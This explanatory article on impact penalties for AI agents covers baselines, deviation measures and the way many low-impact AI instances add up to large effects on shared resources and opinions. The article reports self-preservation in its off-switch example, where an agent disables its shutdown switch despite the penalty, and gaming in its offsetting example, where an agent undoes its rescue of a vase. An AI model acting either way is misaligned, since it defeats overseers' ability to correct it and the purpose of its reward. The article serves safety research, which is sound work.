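# How many individually low-impact AI deployments together change their environment

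## Impact penalties and the environment an agent was trained for

An AI assistant that rewrites the welcome text on one bakery's web page barely changes the web, but the same assistant used by more than a billion people changes a good deal of it. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to a speech by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from a public archive of web snapshots and estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Nearly four-fifths of the increase came from the least connected sites, such as those of dog walkers, roofing contractors and hairdressers.

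Researchers have worked since the mid-2010s on AI systems that keep their side effects small. Their main tool is the impact penalty, a term that lowers a system's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. In nearly all of this work, one system does one task. A separate question is whether small effects per task still add up to a small overall effect when millions of copies are running.

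### Agents, rewards and models

An agent is a system that observes its environment and acts on it. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. An episode is one run of a task from start to end. An instance is one running copy of a model, used for one user or one task.

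Researchers usually describe an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process. It specifies the states the environment can be in, the actions open to the agent, the rewards, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. An environment model is the agent's own version of those probabilities. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, treats the model as optional, since an agent can learn a good policy by trial and error alone. Such an agent still depends on the environment it learned in, because its policy suits the transition probabilities there, even if it never represented them.

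### The penalty

Designers can usually write down a reward for the task itself. Everything around the task is harder. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task is. The second part would have to cover every vase, file and bystander that the agent ought to leave alone, and nobody can write that list. An impact penalty stands in for it. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, the reasoning goes, so a penalty on large changes is a rough approximation to the missing part. In its general form it is

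R′(s) = R(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, R is the reward the designer wrote, and R′ is the reward that training maximizes. The baseline b is the reference state that s is compared with, and the deviation measure d turns the difference between them into a number. The weight λ, which is zero or larger, sets how much each unit of change reduces the reward.

The weight λ on an impact penalty determines which irreversible acts are still worthwhile for an agent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that crosses a room with a vase in the way and an agent that makes an omelette. Both would do something irreversible by default. The first can walk around the vase and lose about a second, but the omelette-maker cannot do its job without breaking eggs. A flat ban on irreversible acts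 would therefore forbid the omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the time saved by smashing the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

An obvious way to choose λ, the weight on the impact penalty, is to start with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) discuss this procedure in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* but did not think it especially safe. The range of useful values might be so narrow that, after a million harmless reductions, the next one could skip it entirely and lead to dangerous behavior.

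### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works where nothing moves except the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer while the agent has to reach a goal square nearby. If the customer eats the sushi, that is an irreversible change from the starting state, and the agent is penalized even though it didn't cause the change, so their trained agent pushed the dish off the belt.

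The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the episode began, and in that state the customer eats too. But this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a vase is riding the belt toward a fall, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. Without the agent, the vase would break, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behavior known as offsetting.

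Armstrong and Levinstein had used a slightly different reference, the world in which the system was never switched on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two references can give different results, because an agent may influence its environment merely by being there. For example, a warehouse that buys a robot may lay off a porter even if the robot stands idle.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the third option, the stepwise inaction baseline. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at its latest step but had still taken all its earlier actions. The agent is penalized for lifting the vase off the belt only once, at the step where it does so. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

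A penalty that compares outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If an agent sets a vase down on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate what happens further on after the agent's action and after inaction, with the agent idle in both simulations, and compare the results. This creates another problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door.

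Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which presents a set of test environments for side effects, gives the example of a driver. If the baseline for measuring impact is one step of inaction, the least disruptive thing the driver can do may be to take both hands off the wheel. Wainwright and Eckersley consider finding a good baseline an unsolved problem, as do Lindner and colleagues.

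### Two deviation measures

Given a baseline, the agent needs a way to measure distance from it. A natural first try is to check how hard it would be to get back. But once the way back is closed, that measure is at its maximum and stays there, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred at no extra charge. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to deal with this. For every possible state x, it compares how easily the agent could get to x from the baseline with how easily it could get there from the actual state, and it averages the losses:

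d(s, b) = average over all x of max( reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

Reach is 1 for the state the agent is already in, shrinks by a fixed factor for each step needed to get to another state, and is 0 if no path to that state exists.

For example, suppose a vase can be on the left shelf, on the right shelf, or broken. The factor is 0.9, every possible change takes one step, and the baseline is the left shelf. If the agent moves the vase to the right shelf, the only loss is that the left shelf is now one step away, so the measure is 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.03. If the agent breaks the vase, the vase can never return to either shelf. The losses are 1 for the left shelf and 0.9 for the right, so the measure is 1.9 ÷ 3, or about 0.63, nineteen times as much. Breaking each further vase would make more states unreachable and add to the total.

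Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty for action a in state s is

Σ | Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) |

where the sum runs over the auxiliary goals, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Q is the most reward the agent could still collect toward a goal after the action in question. Paint spilled on a factory floor makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to reach, so spilling paint is expensive. A scaling factor, usually the total the agent could attain by doing nothing, keeps the number comparable from one situation to the next.

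The auxiliary goals do not have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random in small grid worlds, and five were enough to produce careful behavior. Their explanation is that the ability to reach one goal tends to go with the ability to reach others, so protecting a few arbitrary options also protects many that nobody listed.

Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. Suppose an agent's designers are about to shut it down and it could prevent this. Preventing the shutdown would leave it far more able to pursue every goal than if it were switched off, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this gain.

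Even with this feature, the simplest version of the method failed the off-switch test. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. An agent that disables the switch now can expect a total of 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect 249. The penalty for disabling the switch now is the difference, 1, even though the agent would get nothing if it were switched off. Simulating what happens if the agent then stays idle fixes this, provided the simulation runs far enough.

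Most of this evidence comes from toy environments where researchers can compute every value exactly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same structure to language-model agents that write code, replacing the Q values with scores from weaker overseer models.

### Low impact as a way to stay inside the model

One reason to want a low-impact agent is to avoid side effects such as broken vases, and another is the limits of the agent's own competence. The agent computes both the baseline and the impact measure using its own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel (2023) stress in *Low-impact agency* that this model is always imperfect. Some of the imperfection is harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that happens to decide a very close election by serving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits that morning. They would still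 call the breakfast low-impact, since nobody could have predicted the effect. The imperfection is more serious when the world stops behaving as the model predicts.

A standard defense against a somewhat inaccurate model is to stop assuming that the transition probabilities are known exactly and to plan for an uncertainty set, the collection of possible environments in which the agent must still perform acceptably. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the idea to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, and describes it as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks the worst environment in the set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, the set contains every environment that is plausible given the data, and the solution is the policy that guarantees the highest worst-case return across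 all of them.

Suppose a warehouse robot can use a short aisle, which takes 10 minutes when clear and 30 when people are blocking it, or a longer route that always takes 15. The chance of a blocked aisle, estimated from past records, is between 5% and 15%. This range is the uncertainty set. Even at 15%, the aisle takes 13 minutes on average, so the cautious robot uses it, and its owner can count on an average of 13 minutes or less. If the chance rose to 40%, the aisle would average 18 minutes, making it the slower route, and the owner's guarantee would no longer hold because it only covers chances between 5% and 15%.

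Designers have good reason to keep the set tight, because a larger one can make the robot too cautious. If the set included obstruction rates up to 50%, the worst case for the aisle would be 20 minutes, and the robot would take the long way round every time, even on ordinary days when one trip in ten meets an obstruction and the aisle would average 12 minutes. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, say that existing ways of building these sets already lead to impractically conservative behavior.

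An impact penalty could protect the guarantee by keeping the world within the set that the guarantee already covers. The robot's model includes routes and travel times, but it reduces the forklift drivers' habits to one number, the chance of a blocked aisle. If the robot keeps leaving crates at the far end, the drivers start parking in the aisle, and that chance changes. The robot has then altered its own odds by changing something outside its model. A robot that disturbs little gives the drivers no reason to change their habits, so its actions won't push the odds out of the interval and break the guarantee.

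Armstrong and Levinstein similarly proposed tracking a vast number of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and keeping the AI inside the region where all of them stay close to the values they would have had without it. Naiff and Goel add that an impact measure has to be accurate only for small changes, provided it is good enough elsewhere to steer the agent back toward the baseline. An agent that stays near the baseline can therefore use a cruder measure and needs to know less about distant, unfamiliar worlds.

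For a single agent, the argument is plausible but not proven. The penalty measures distance between states, while the uncertainty set concerns transition probabilities, and a small change in state can in principle correspond to a large change in transition probabilities. The environment also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. At best, the penalty can ensure that this agent does not itself push the environment out of the uncertainty set.

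That promise concerns one agent at a time. Near the end of their 2015 paper, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even though none of them does individually. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they call a patch. In the warehouse, a robot that raises the chance of a blocked aisle from 10% to 10.1% stays well inside the interval. If these contributions simply add, three hundred such robots raise the chance to 40%.

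## How negligible effects add up across many copies

Three hundred robots raise the chance of a blocked aisle from 10% to 40% only if every robot's contribution increases that chance and none wears off. Neither condition is certain. The combined result of N small effects depends on their direction, how correlated they are, how long they last, and whether the change they produce alters what later instances do.

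For chatbots, N is very large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) mentions 1.2 billion weekly users. If each starts just one conversation a week, they start about 62 billion a year. Other companies' software also calls OpenAI's models directly. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI put this traffic at more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, or about 22 trillion a day.

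### Direction

Suppose each of a million instances moves some shared quantity up or down by one unit, depending on a coin toss. The ups and downs nearly cancel. The standard deviation of the total change, which measures how far from zero it typically ends up, is the square root of a million, or 1,000 units. If every instance moved the quantity up, the total change would be 1,000,000 units.

If 50.1% of the instances push up by one unit and 49.9% push down by one unit, the mean effect ε is 0.002 units. Across 1 million instances, the expected total Nε is 2,000 units, twice the typical contribution of chance. Across 1.2 billion instances, the mean effect contributes 2.4 million units and chance only about 35,000. Nε grows in proportion to N, while the random part grows with √N, so any nonzero mean effect eventually outweighs chance. The two contributions are equal at N = (σ/ε)², where σ is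 the standard deviation of a single effect. Here σ is almost exactly 1, so they are equal at about 250,000 instances.

The same arithmetic makes the tilt hard to detect beforehand. In a trial of 1,000 conversations, it would add 2 units, while chance would typically shift the total by about 32. A developer would need roughly a million conversations for the tilt's expected effect to be two standard deviations from zero.

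Harm can grow faster than the number of copies causing it. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of ways AI could harm whole societies, describes a bot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people on the same day, the park is terribly crowded. If every visitor slightly annoys every other visitor, doubling the number of visitors roughly quadruples the total annoyance.

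### Correlation

The coin tosses were independent, so the direction of one instance's effect gave no clue to the direction of another's. Let c be the correlation between the effects of two instances. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, has N terms of σ², one for each instance, and N(N − 1) terms of cσ², one for each ordered pair of instances. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average effect:

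[Nσ² + N(N − 1)cσ²] / N² = (1 − c)σ²/N + cσ²

The part divided by N shrinks toward zero as the fleet grows. The remainder, cσ², doesn't depend on N, so adding instances doesn't reduce it. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call this remainder a floor, and they found this kind of correlated behavior among language models that trade. The floor is not always harmful. In their simulated market, traders that shared accurate information together pushed the price toward the asset's true value.

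Even a low correlation between instances makes a large difference to the total effect. The table shows the typical size of that effect when each instance moves the quantity by one unit.

| Instances | Independent directions | Correlation of 0.01 | All in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,005 | 1,000,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in a pair of instances, or even in a hundred. Among a million, it makes the total a hundred times larger than it would be if the instances were independent. The correlation doesn't determine the total's direction. If ε is zero, the fleet is as likely to end up 100,000 units down as 100,000 units up.

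A little overlap between tasks is enough to produce such a correlation. Suppose a million instances are split evenly among a hundred situations. All the instances in one situation push the same way, and the direction varies at random between situations. Only about one pair of instances in a hundred then shares a situation, so c is about 0.01. If the same million instances were split among ten thousand situations, c would fall to about 0.0001 and the typical total to about 10,000 units. Variety in what the instances are doing therefore helps their effects cancel.

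### Why copies are not a crowd

People who face the same question bring different knowledge and habits to it, but copies of one model share the same weights, the numbers learned from training data that determine how the model responds. Given the same prompt, the copies therefore compute the same probabilities for every possible answer. Their answers can differ only because each copy draws at random from those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

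Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little that draw contributes. They put 529 numerical estimation questions to 15 models with publicly available weights and averaged the answers of up to thirty copies of each model. If the copies' errors had been independent and centered on the right answer to each question, averaging thirty copies would have cut a single copy's error by 74–79%, but the median reduction was 1.7%.

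Across questions, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A formula from survey statistics, N/(1 + (N − 1)c), gives the number of independent respondents equivalent to N copies whose errors have correlation c. Thirty copies are equivalent to 1.10 independent respondents, and so are a million. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty of them equivalent to 1.65 independent respondents.

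These correlations arise because the copies' answers to any single question scattered independently around the same wrong answer. If a fleet faces one question repeatedly, that shared error acts like a constant ε and adds up in full. If it faces many different questions, some shared errors are overestimates and others are underestimates, so they partly cancel. But all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which limits the cancelling.

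Fortuna and Bertalanič made four of the models more random by raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0. The answers became more than four times as dispersed, but the error of a team of ten changed by at most about 1%. When copies read each other's answers and revised their own, the spread fell by 93% and the shared error did not change. The models were small, with at most 72 billion weights, and had no opportunity for extended reasoning.

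Larger models also vary less than people, though the gap differs widely between models. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, found that repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability among human participants, while those from Claude Opus showed 10%. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer survey questions in the role of a described person. The model's run-to-run variance was about 12% of the variance among real people that the description leaves unexplained. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), which compares how people and models interpret words such as "only" and "even", a model's ratings were highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2. Raising the temperature adds little variation when a model puts nearly all its probability on one response.

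Using models from several developers gives only limited independence. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, eight times each, and 95% of the answers were "oak". In an older survey of American students, 31% named the oak first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

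Most of these experiments gave every copy the same prompt. In ordinary use, copies receive different requests from different people, often with a long conversation history, so the correlation across all of them must be well below 0.9. But it would have to be extremely low to be harmless. With a million copies, even a correlation of 0.0001 makes the total ten times as large as it would be if the copies were independent.

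### Persistence

Direction and correlation determine how much a fleet adds in one period, such as a month. What is left at the end of many periods also depends on how quickly the change fades. Let D be the accumulated change. In each period a fraction δ of it disappears and the fleet adds another Nε:

D(next) = (1 − δ)D + Nε

The level stops rising once the amount that disappears, δD, equals the amount the fleet adds. This happens at D = Nε/δ.

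The million instances with a mean effect of 0.002 units add 2,000 units a month. If half of the accumulated change fades each month, the level settles at 4,000 units and gets most of the way there within three months. If only 1% fades each month, the level settles at 200,000 units, but it reaches only about 22,700 units, or 11% of that, after one year and takes 69 months to get halfway. If the operator then switched off the whole fleet, half of the accumulated change would still be there 69 months later.

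The effects of political persuasion by chatbots can fade within weeks. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on experiments with partisan chatbots, told reporters that about half of the effect of a brief conversation remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). δ is therefore about 1/2 per month in Britain and 2/3 in the United States. If people had one such conversation every month and the effect kept fading at the same rate, the total shift would level off at 2 times the effect of one conversation in Britain and 1.5 times in the United States, so repetition alone would not change opinions very much. However, a single follow-up can't establish that the fading continues. The effect that remains after a month may last, in which case later conversations would keep adding to it.

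Critch and Russell compare unregulated algorithms to lead in food, where no one can perceive the amount in a single meal but small amounts slowly accumulate and cause mental health problems. A web page also stays up until somebody changes or removes it. δ is small for changes like these, so a mean effect far too small to matter in one month can matter after several years.

### Feedback

So far we have treated the mean effect ε as constant, regardless of how the fleet has already changed its environment. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story in which ε changes. A company builds a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. In a six-month test, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it, so an open-source version goes online. Eventually more than half of all people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their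 stress, and many begin to consider leaving a job or dropping out of college.

The thought would ordinarily pass, but the bot has given their friends the same advice, and people find a step easier to take when they see their friends considering it. Whole groups of friends quit their jobs together, and unemployment rises. The test did not recruit whole groups of friends, so its results did not include the effect of one friend on another. The story illustrates a mechanism and is not evidence that any chatbot has had this effect.

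One more term in the recursion represents such feedback:

D(next) = (1 − δ + g)D + Nε

Here g is the additional change that each unit of existing change causes in one period. If g is positive but smaller than δ, the level still settles, at Nε/(δ − g). If g equals δ, the level rises by Nε every period without end. If g is larger than δ, the growth accelerates.

Critch and Russell give no rates, but invented ones show how the test could go so well. Let D be the share of users who are seriously thinking of quitting. Each month the bot's own advice adds 1% of users to this group, and half of the group drops the idea. If friends didn't influence each other, D would settle at 2%. Suppose that each person in the group would persuade 0.6 friends a month, on average, to consider quitting if all their friends used the bot, and proportionally fewer if only some did.

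In a test where 5% of the participants' friends use the bot, g is 0.03 and the share settles at 2.1%, almost the same as with no influence. When half of the friends use it, g is 0.3 and the share settles at 5%. When 90% use it, g is 0.54, which is more than δ, so the share keeps growing, reaching 15% after one year and 39% after two. The growth must eventually stop, if only because the group runs out of people to win over, but this simple formula can't show where.

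Giving milder advice might not prevent this. If the bot's own advice added 0.5% of users a month instead of 1%, the share would reach 15% after about twenty months instead of twelve, but it would keep growing. Whether a change settles depends on g and δ, not on ε, so a smaller ε can prevent runaway growth only if it also weakens friends' influence on each other.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a person's next question may partly reflect what the assistant said before, so it is a mistake to treat each request as independent. They add that these feedback loops between users and assistants do not always escalate, since other experiences and social conditions can weaken them. Text that models write can also enter the training data of later models.

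Feedback can also shrink a change. Suppose the lunch-break bots check how crowded Central Park was yesterday and recommend it less after a busy day. Everyone goes home in the evening, so δ is 1 and only the bots' reaction carries over from one day to the next. If every thousand extra visitors yesterday keep 500 people away today, g is −0.5 and attendance soon settles at two-thirds of what it would have been. If they keep 1,200 away, the correction overshoots, so the park is packed one day and nearly empty the next, and the swings grow. This is more likely when the copies all react to the same information in the same way.

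### When effects cancel

Effects on an average cancel when instances push different users in opposite directions by about the same amount. An experiment on political persuasion shows how this could happen. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 21 points.

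One percentage point is a small shift for any individual, but if a chatbot shifted 1.2 billion users by that much in the same direction, it would change the answers of 12 million people. The experimental chatbot would not do this, because it argued with both supporters and opponents of the policy. If the two sides were equal in number and moved equally far, the average would stay the same. With a 60–40 split, one-point shifts on both sides would move the average 0.2 points toward the smaller side.

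Even if supporters and opponents were equal in number, the two groups would end up closer together, because supporters would have become a little less supportive and opponents a little less opposed. A pollster who tracked only the average would miss this change.

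## What a penalty on one episode registers and what it misses

Suppose a million households in one region each use an instance of the same AI assistant to water the garden. The gardens all draw on the same underground water. Watering one garden for a month lowers the water table by 0.0001 millimeters, which no instrument could detect. Together, the million instances lower it by 100 millimeters a month, and some shallow wells run dry.

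The developer trained the assistant with an impact penalty computed for one garden over one month. How much of the 100 millimeters the penalty registers depends on its formula, its weight λ and its baseline. The gardens and their numbers are invented, so the calculations based on them are illustrations, not published results.

### Four penalties on the same fleet

Here N is 1,000,000, ε is 0.0001 and the total change Nε is 100. For now λ is 1, so the penalty equals the measured change.

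A linear penalty equals the size of the change, so it is 0.0001 for each instance and 100 for the whole fleet, which is how far the water table fell.

A designer might prefer to square the change, because harm often grows faster than the change that causes it. The penalty on one instance is then 0.0001², or 0.00000001, and the fleet's penalties sum to 0.01. If a single agent had lowered the water table by 100 millimeters, its penalty would have been 100², or 10,000, a million times the fleet's total. Squaring the sum of a million effects produces a million squares, one for each instance, and nearly a trillion products, one for each ordered pair of instances. The fleet's total is smaller because penalties computed for each instance in isolation include only the squares.

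The designer could instead penalize each instance for how much it raises the square of the total. If the other instances lower the water table by 99.9999 millimeters, one more garden raises the square from 99.9999² to 100², an increase of about 0.02, which is two million times the square of the instance's own effect. These penalties sum to about 20,000, twice the square of the total, because each is calculated as if its instance were the last to arrive. If each penalty included only the effects of earlier instances and its own, the first would be almost zero, the last would be about 0.02, and the sum would be exactly 10,000.

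Finally, a linear penalty might ignore any change below a tolerance of 0.001 millimeters. Each instance's change is smaller than that, so every penalty is zero.

| Penalty | On each instance | Sum over the fleet | On one agent that makes the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 100 | 100 |
| Square of the instance's own effect | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Increase in the square of the total | about 0.02 | about 20,000 | 10,000 |
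| Linear, with a tolerance of 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The linear result extends to any measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose the penalty on each instance is the distance between the world just before it acts and the world just after. Then the penalties add up to at least the distance between the world before the first instance acts and the world after the last. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both satisfy the inequality as long as every instance applies the same measure without rescaling it, but squaring the distance or ignoring changes below a tolerance breaks it.

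However, the penalties can sum to more than the total change. If half of the instances pumped water out and the other half let the same amount of rainwater soak in, the water table would not change, but penalties on absolute changes would still sum to 100. They would discourage adding water as much as removing it. Lindner and colleagues raise a similar objection for single agents. If an AI discovered a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

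### Why designers want a tolerance

Of the four penalties, the one with a tolerance misses the most, but designers have a strong reason to include a tolerance. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on low-impact agents, notes that even twitching a thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually nudge atoms on the far side of the galaxy. If the penalty counted everything an action affects, however slightly, every action would get the maximum penalty, so it would no longer influence the agent's choice.

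Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world using coarse variables. They allow a whole county's electricity consumption, if the AI's share is likely to be indistinguishable from noise, but not the AI's own consumption, which would immediately reveal whether it was on. If the county had a million AIs, their combined consumption might be detectable even though each AI would still meet the condition.

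They also consider defining low impact as being undetectable. A person who lived in 19th-century London and of whom no trace remains probably had very little impact. To measure detectability, they ask how much data about the future an ideal observer would need before the evidence favored one answer by ten to one on whether the AI had been turned on.

Suppose the water table naturally varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 50 millimeters. An observer would need to average about a trillion independent readings before one garden's effect reached two standard deviations of the remaining noise. The fleet's effect reaches that level in a single reading.

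Unpredictable effects raise the same difficulty. Armstrong and Levinstein's breakfast-making AI counts as low-impact even if the apricots it serves decide an election, because nobody could have predicted that. But suppose a million assistants serve apricots, and apricots make each voter 0.1 percentage points more likely to choose a particular candidate. A statistician could predict about a thousand extra votes for that candidate, though not identify any voter whose vote had changed.

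### Harm that levels off

Penalizing each instance for the harm it adds to the total works well when each new instance adds more harm than the last, but it can fail when the total levels off. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that carry large shelves through a narrow corridor. One robot causes little or no trouble, but several at once keep human workers out. Once ten robots are in the way, an eleventh makes hardly any difference, so the paper models the harm with a logarithm.

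In the simplest version of their formula, n robots do ln(n + 1) units of harm. Eleven robots then do 2.48 units, of which the eleventh adds only 0.087. If each robot is penalized by that amount, the penalties sum to about 0.96, less than two-fifths of the harm. In the extreme case, where ten robots are enough to block the corridor completely, removing any one of eleven would change nothing, so none would get a penalty.

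Rustagi and Saisubramanian instead calculate one penalty for the whole team and divide it up, giving larger shares to robots that could have done more to reduce the harm. They compared methods on two small wheeled robots making deliveries, in a layout that made it impossible to avoid side effects entirely. With no correction, the robots ran into side effects 40.3% of the time. Penalizing each robot for the difference it made gave 38.9%, no real improvement given the variation between runs. A method that treats the other robot as part of the environment gave 46.8%. The divided penalty gave 10.3%.

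### A penalty too small to change the decision

Even a linear penalty that sums to the full 100 may not save any water. Training favors watering a garden whenever the gain, g, is larger than λε. Suppose a healthy garden adds 0.01 units of reward. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.0001, a hundredth of the gain, so every instance waters its garden and the water table falls by the full 100 millimeters.

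This may be the right outcome. The million gardens are worth 10,000 units in total, and if each millimeter of fall in the water table does one unit of harm, the total harm is only 100 units. The correct λ is the harm done by the next millimeter, in the same units as the reward. If harm is proportional to the fall, this λ is the same for one garden as for a million.

If harm is the square of the fall in the water table, the correct λ depends on the size of the fleet. When the water table has fallen by D millimeters, harm rises at a rate of 2D per additional millimeter. That rate is 200 when the whole fleet is watering, but only 0.0002 when a single garden is. With λ at 200, the linear penalty on each instance is 0.02, the same as a penalty on the amount that instance adds to the square of the total fall. A linear penalty can restrain the fleet if the designer sets λ using the fall caused by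 the whole fleet.

However, 200 may be too high once instances start to hold back. Suppose the gains from the gardens are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, and harm is still the square of the fall.

| λ | Gardens watered | Total gain | Harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 7,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 200 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best value of λ is 100. At that value, the instances water only the more valuable half of the gardens, and the water table falls by 50 millimeters. Lowering it by one more millimeter would then do 100 units of harm. If twice as many households used the assistant, the best value would rise to about 133. A developer who fixes λ during training would therefore need to know how many people will use the product.

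### How developers choose λ

In practice, researchers choose λ by testing values on one agent. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 on an agent in small grid worlds. They trained it for 10,000 episodes and kept the value that gave the best average performance over the last hundred. They measured performance by a score for doing the task safely, which the agent never saw.

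The same search on a single garden would set λ to 0.1, the lowest value on the list. Watering one garden does 0.00000001 units of harm, so a higher λ would leave more of the less valuable gardens dry and prevent almost no harm. With λ at 0.1, the fleet would water 99.95% of the gardens.

Testing agents one at a time tends to favor a lower penalty weight λ, because the penalty usually reduces performance. Wainwright and Eckersley compared several values of λ on a hundred levels of their test environment. Training with the penalty almost always made the agent worse at its task, and no single value was clearly best.

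Lindner and colleagues mention another way to interpret λ. A designer could limit the agent's impact instead of subtracting a penalty, and for a suitable λ both methods lead to the same behavior. In that case, λ is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, or roughly how much reward the agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser. It is zero if the agent never gets close to the limit. If the region's limit is a fall of 50 millimeters, λ is 100 for the fleet and 0 for a single garden, since one garden could never reach the limit.

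Lindner and colleagues recommend testing a penalty in a series of increasingly realistic environments. They suggest running a trading system on historical data, for example, and then giving it deliberately extreme inputs. In a fleet, each copy's real environment includes all the other copies, and data from before the release can't show how the world responds to them.

Penalties are easier to calibrate when the harm from one episode is large enough to see. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines language-model agents that do one another favors while working on software, when a favor can damage an absent team's work. With an explicit side-effect penalty, harm to the absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1% in the cases designed as traps. The share of favors granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for favors fell by the same amount.

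The researchers also tried automatic feedback that reported downstream errors to the agents. One version listed every file edited in the last round, and the other identified the exact code that had broken a test. Their results suggest this helps agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to do so. But the feedback depends on an edit breaking something. Each garden's 0.0001 millimeters breaks nothing by itself, so there would be no error to report.

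### Baselines that absorb earlier drift

When the second month begins, the water table is already 100 millimeters lower. The inaction baseline for a new episode starts from that lower level, and the stepwise inaction baseline includes even more of the decline because it resets at every step. If no rain refills the ground, the water table is 1,200 millimeters lower after a year, but the deviation for one garden in one month is still 0.0001.

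The linear penalty counts all of this change. Over twelve months, the fleet's penalties sum to 1,200, which equals the whole fall. The squares of the individual effects sum to only 0.12, whereas the square of the whole fall is 1,440,000.

The penalty for raising the square of the total depends on where the total starts. The penalty would reach 0.24 for the last garden of the year if the total were measured from the level before the assistant's release. If the baseline is reset each month, the penalty never exceeds 0.02, even if a fall of one more millimeter now does twelve times as much harm as it did at the end of the first month. An instance that starts every episode from a fresh baseline will therefore water as freely in a depleted region as in a healthy one.

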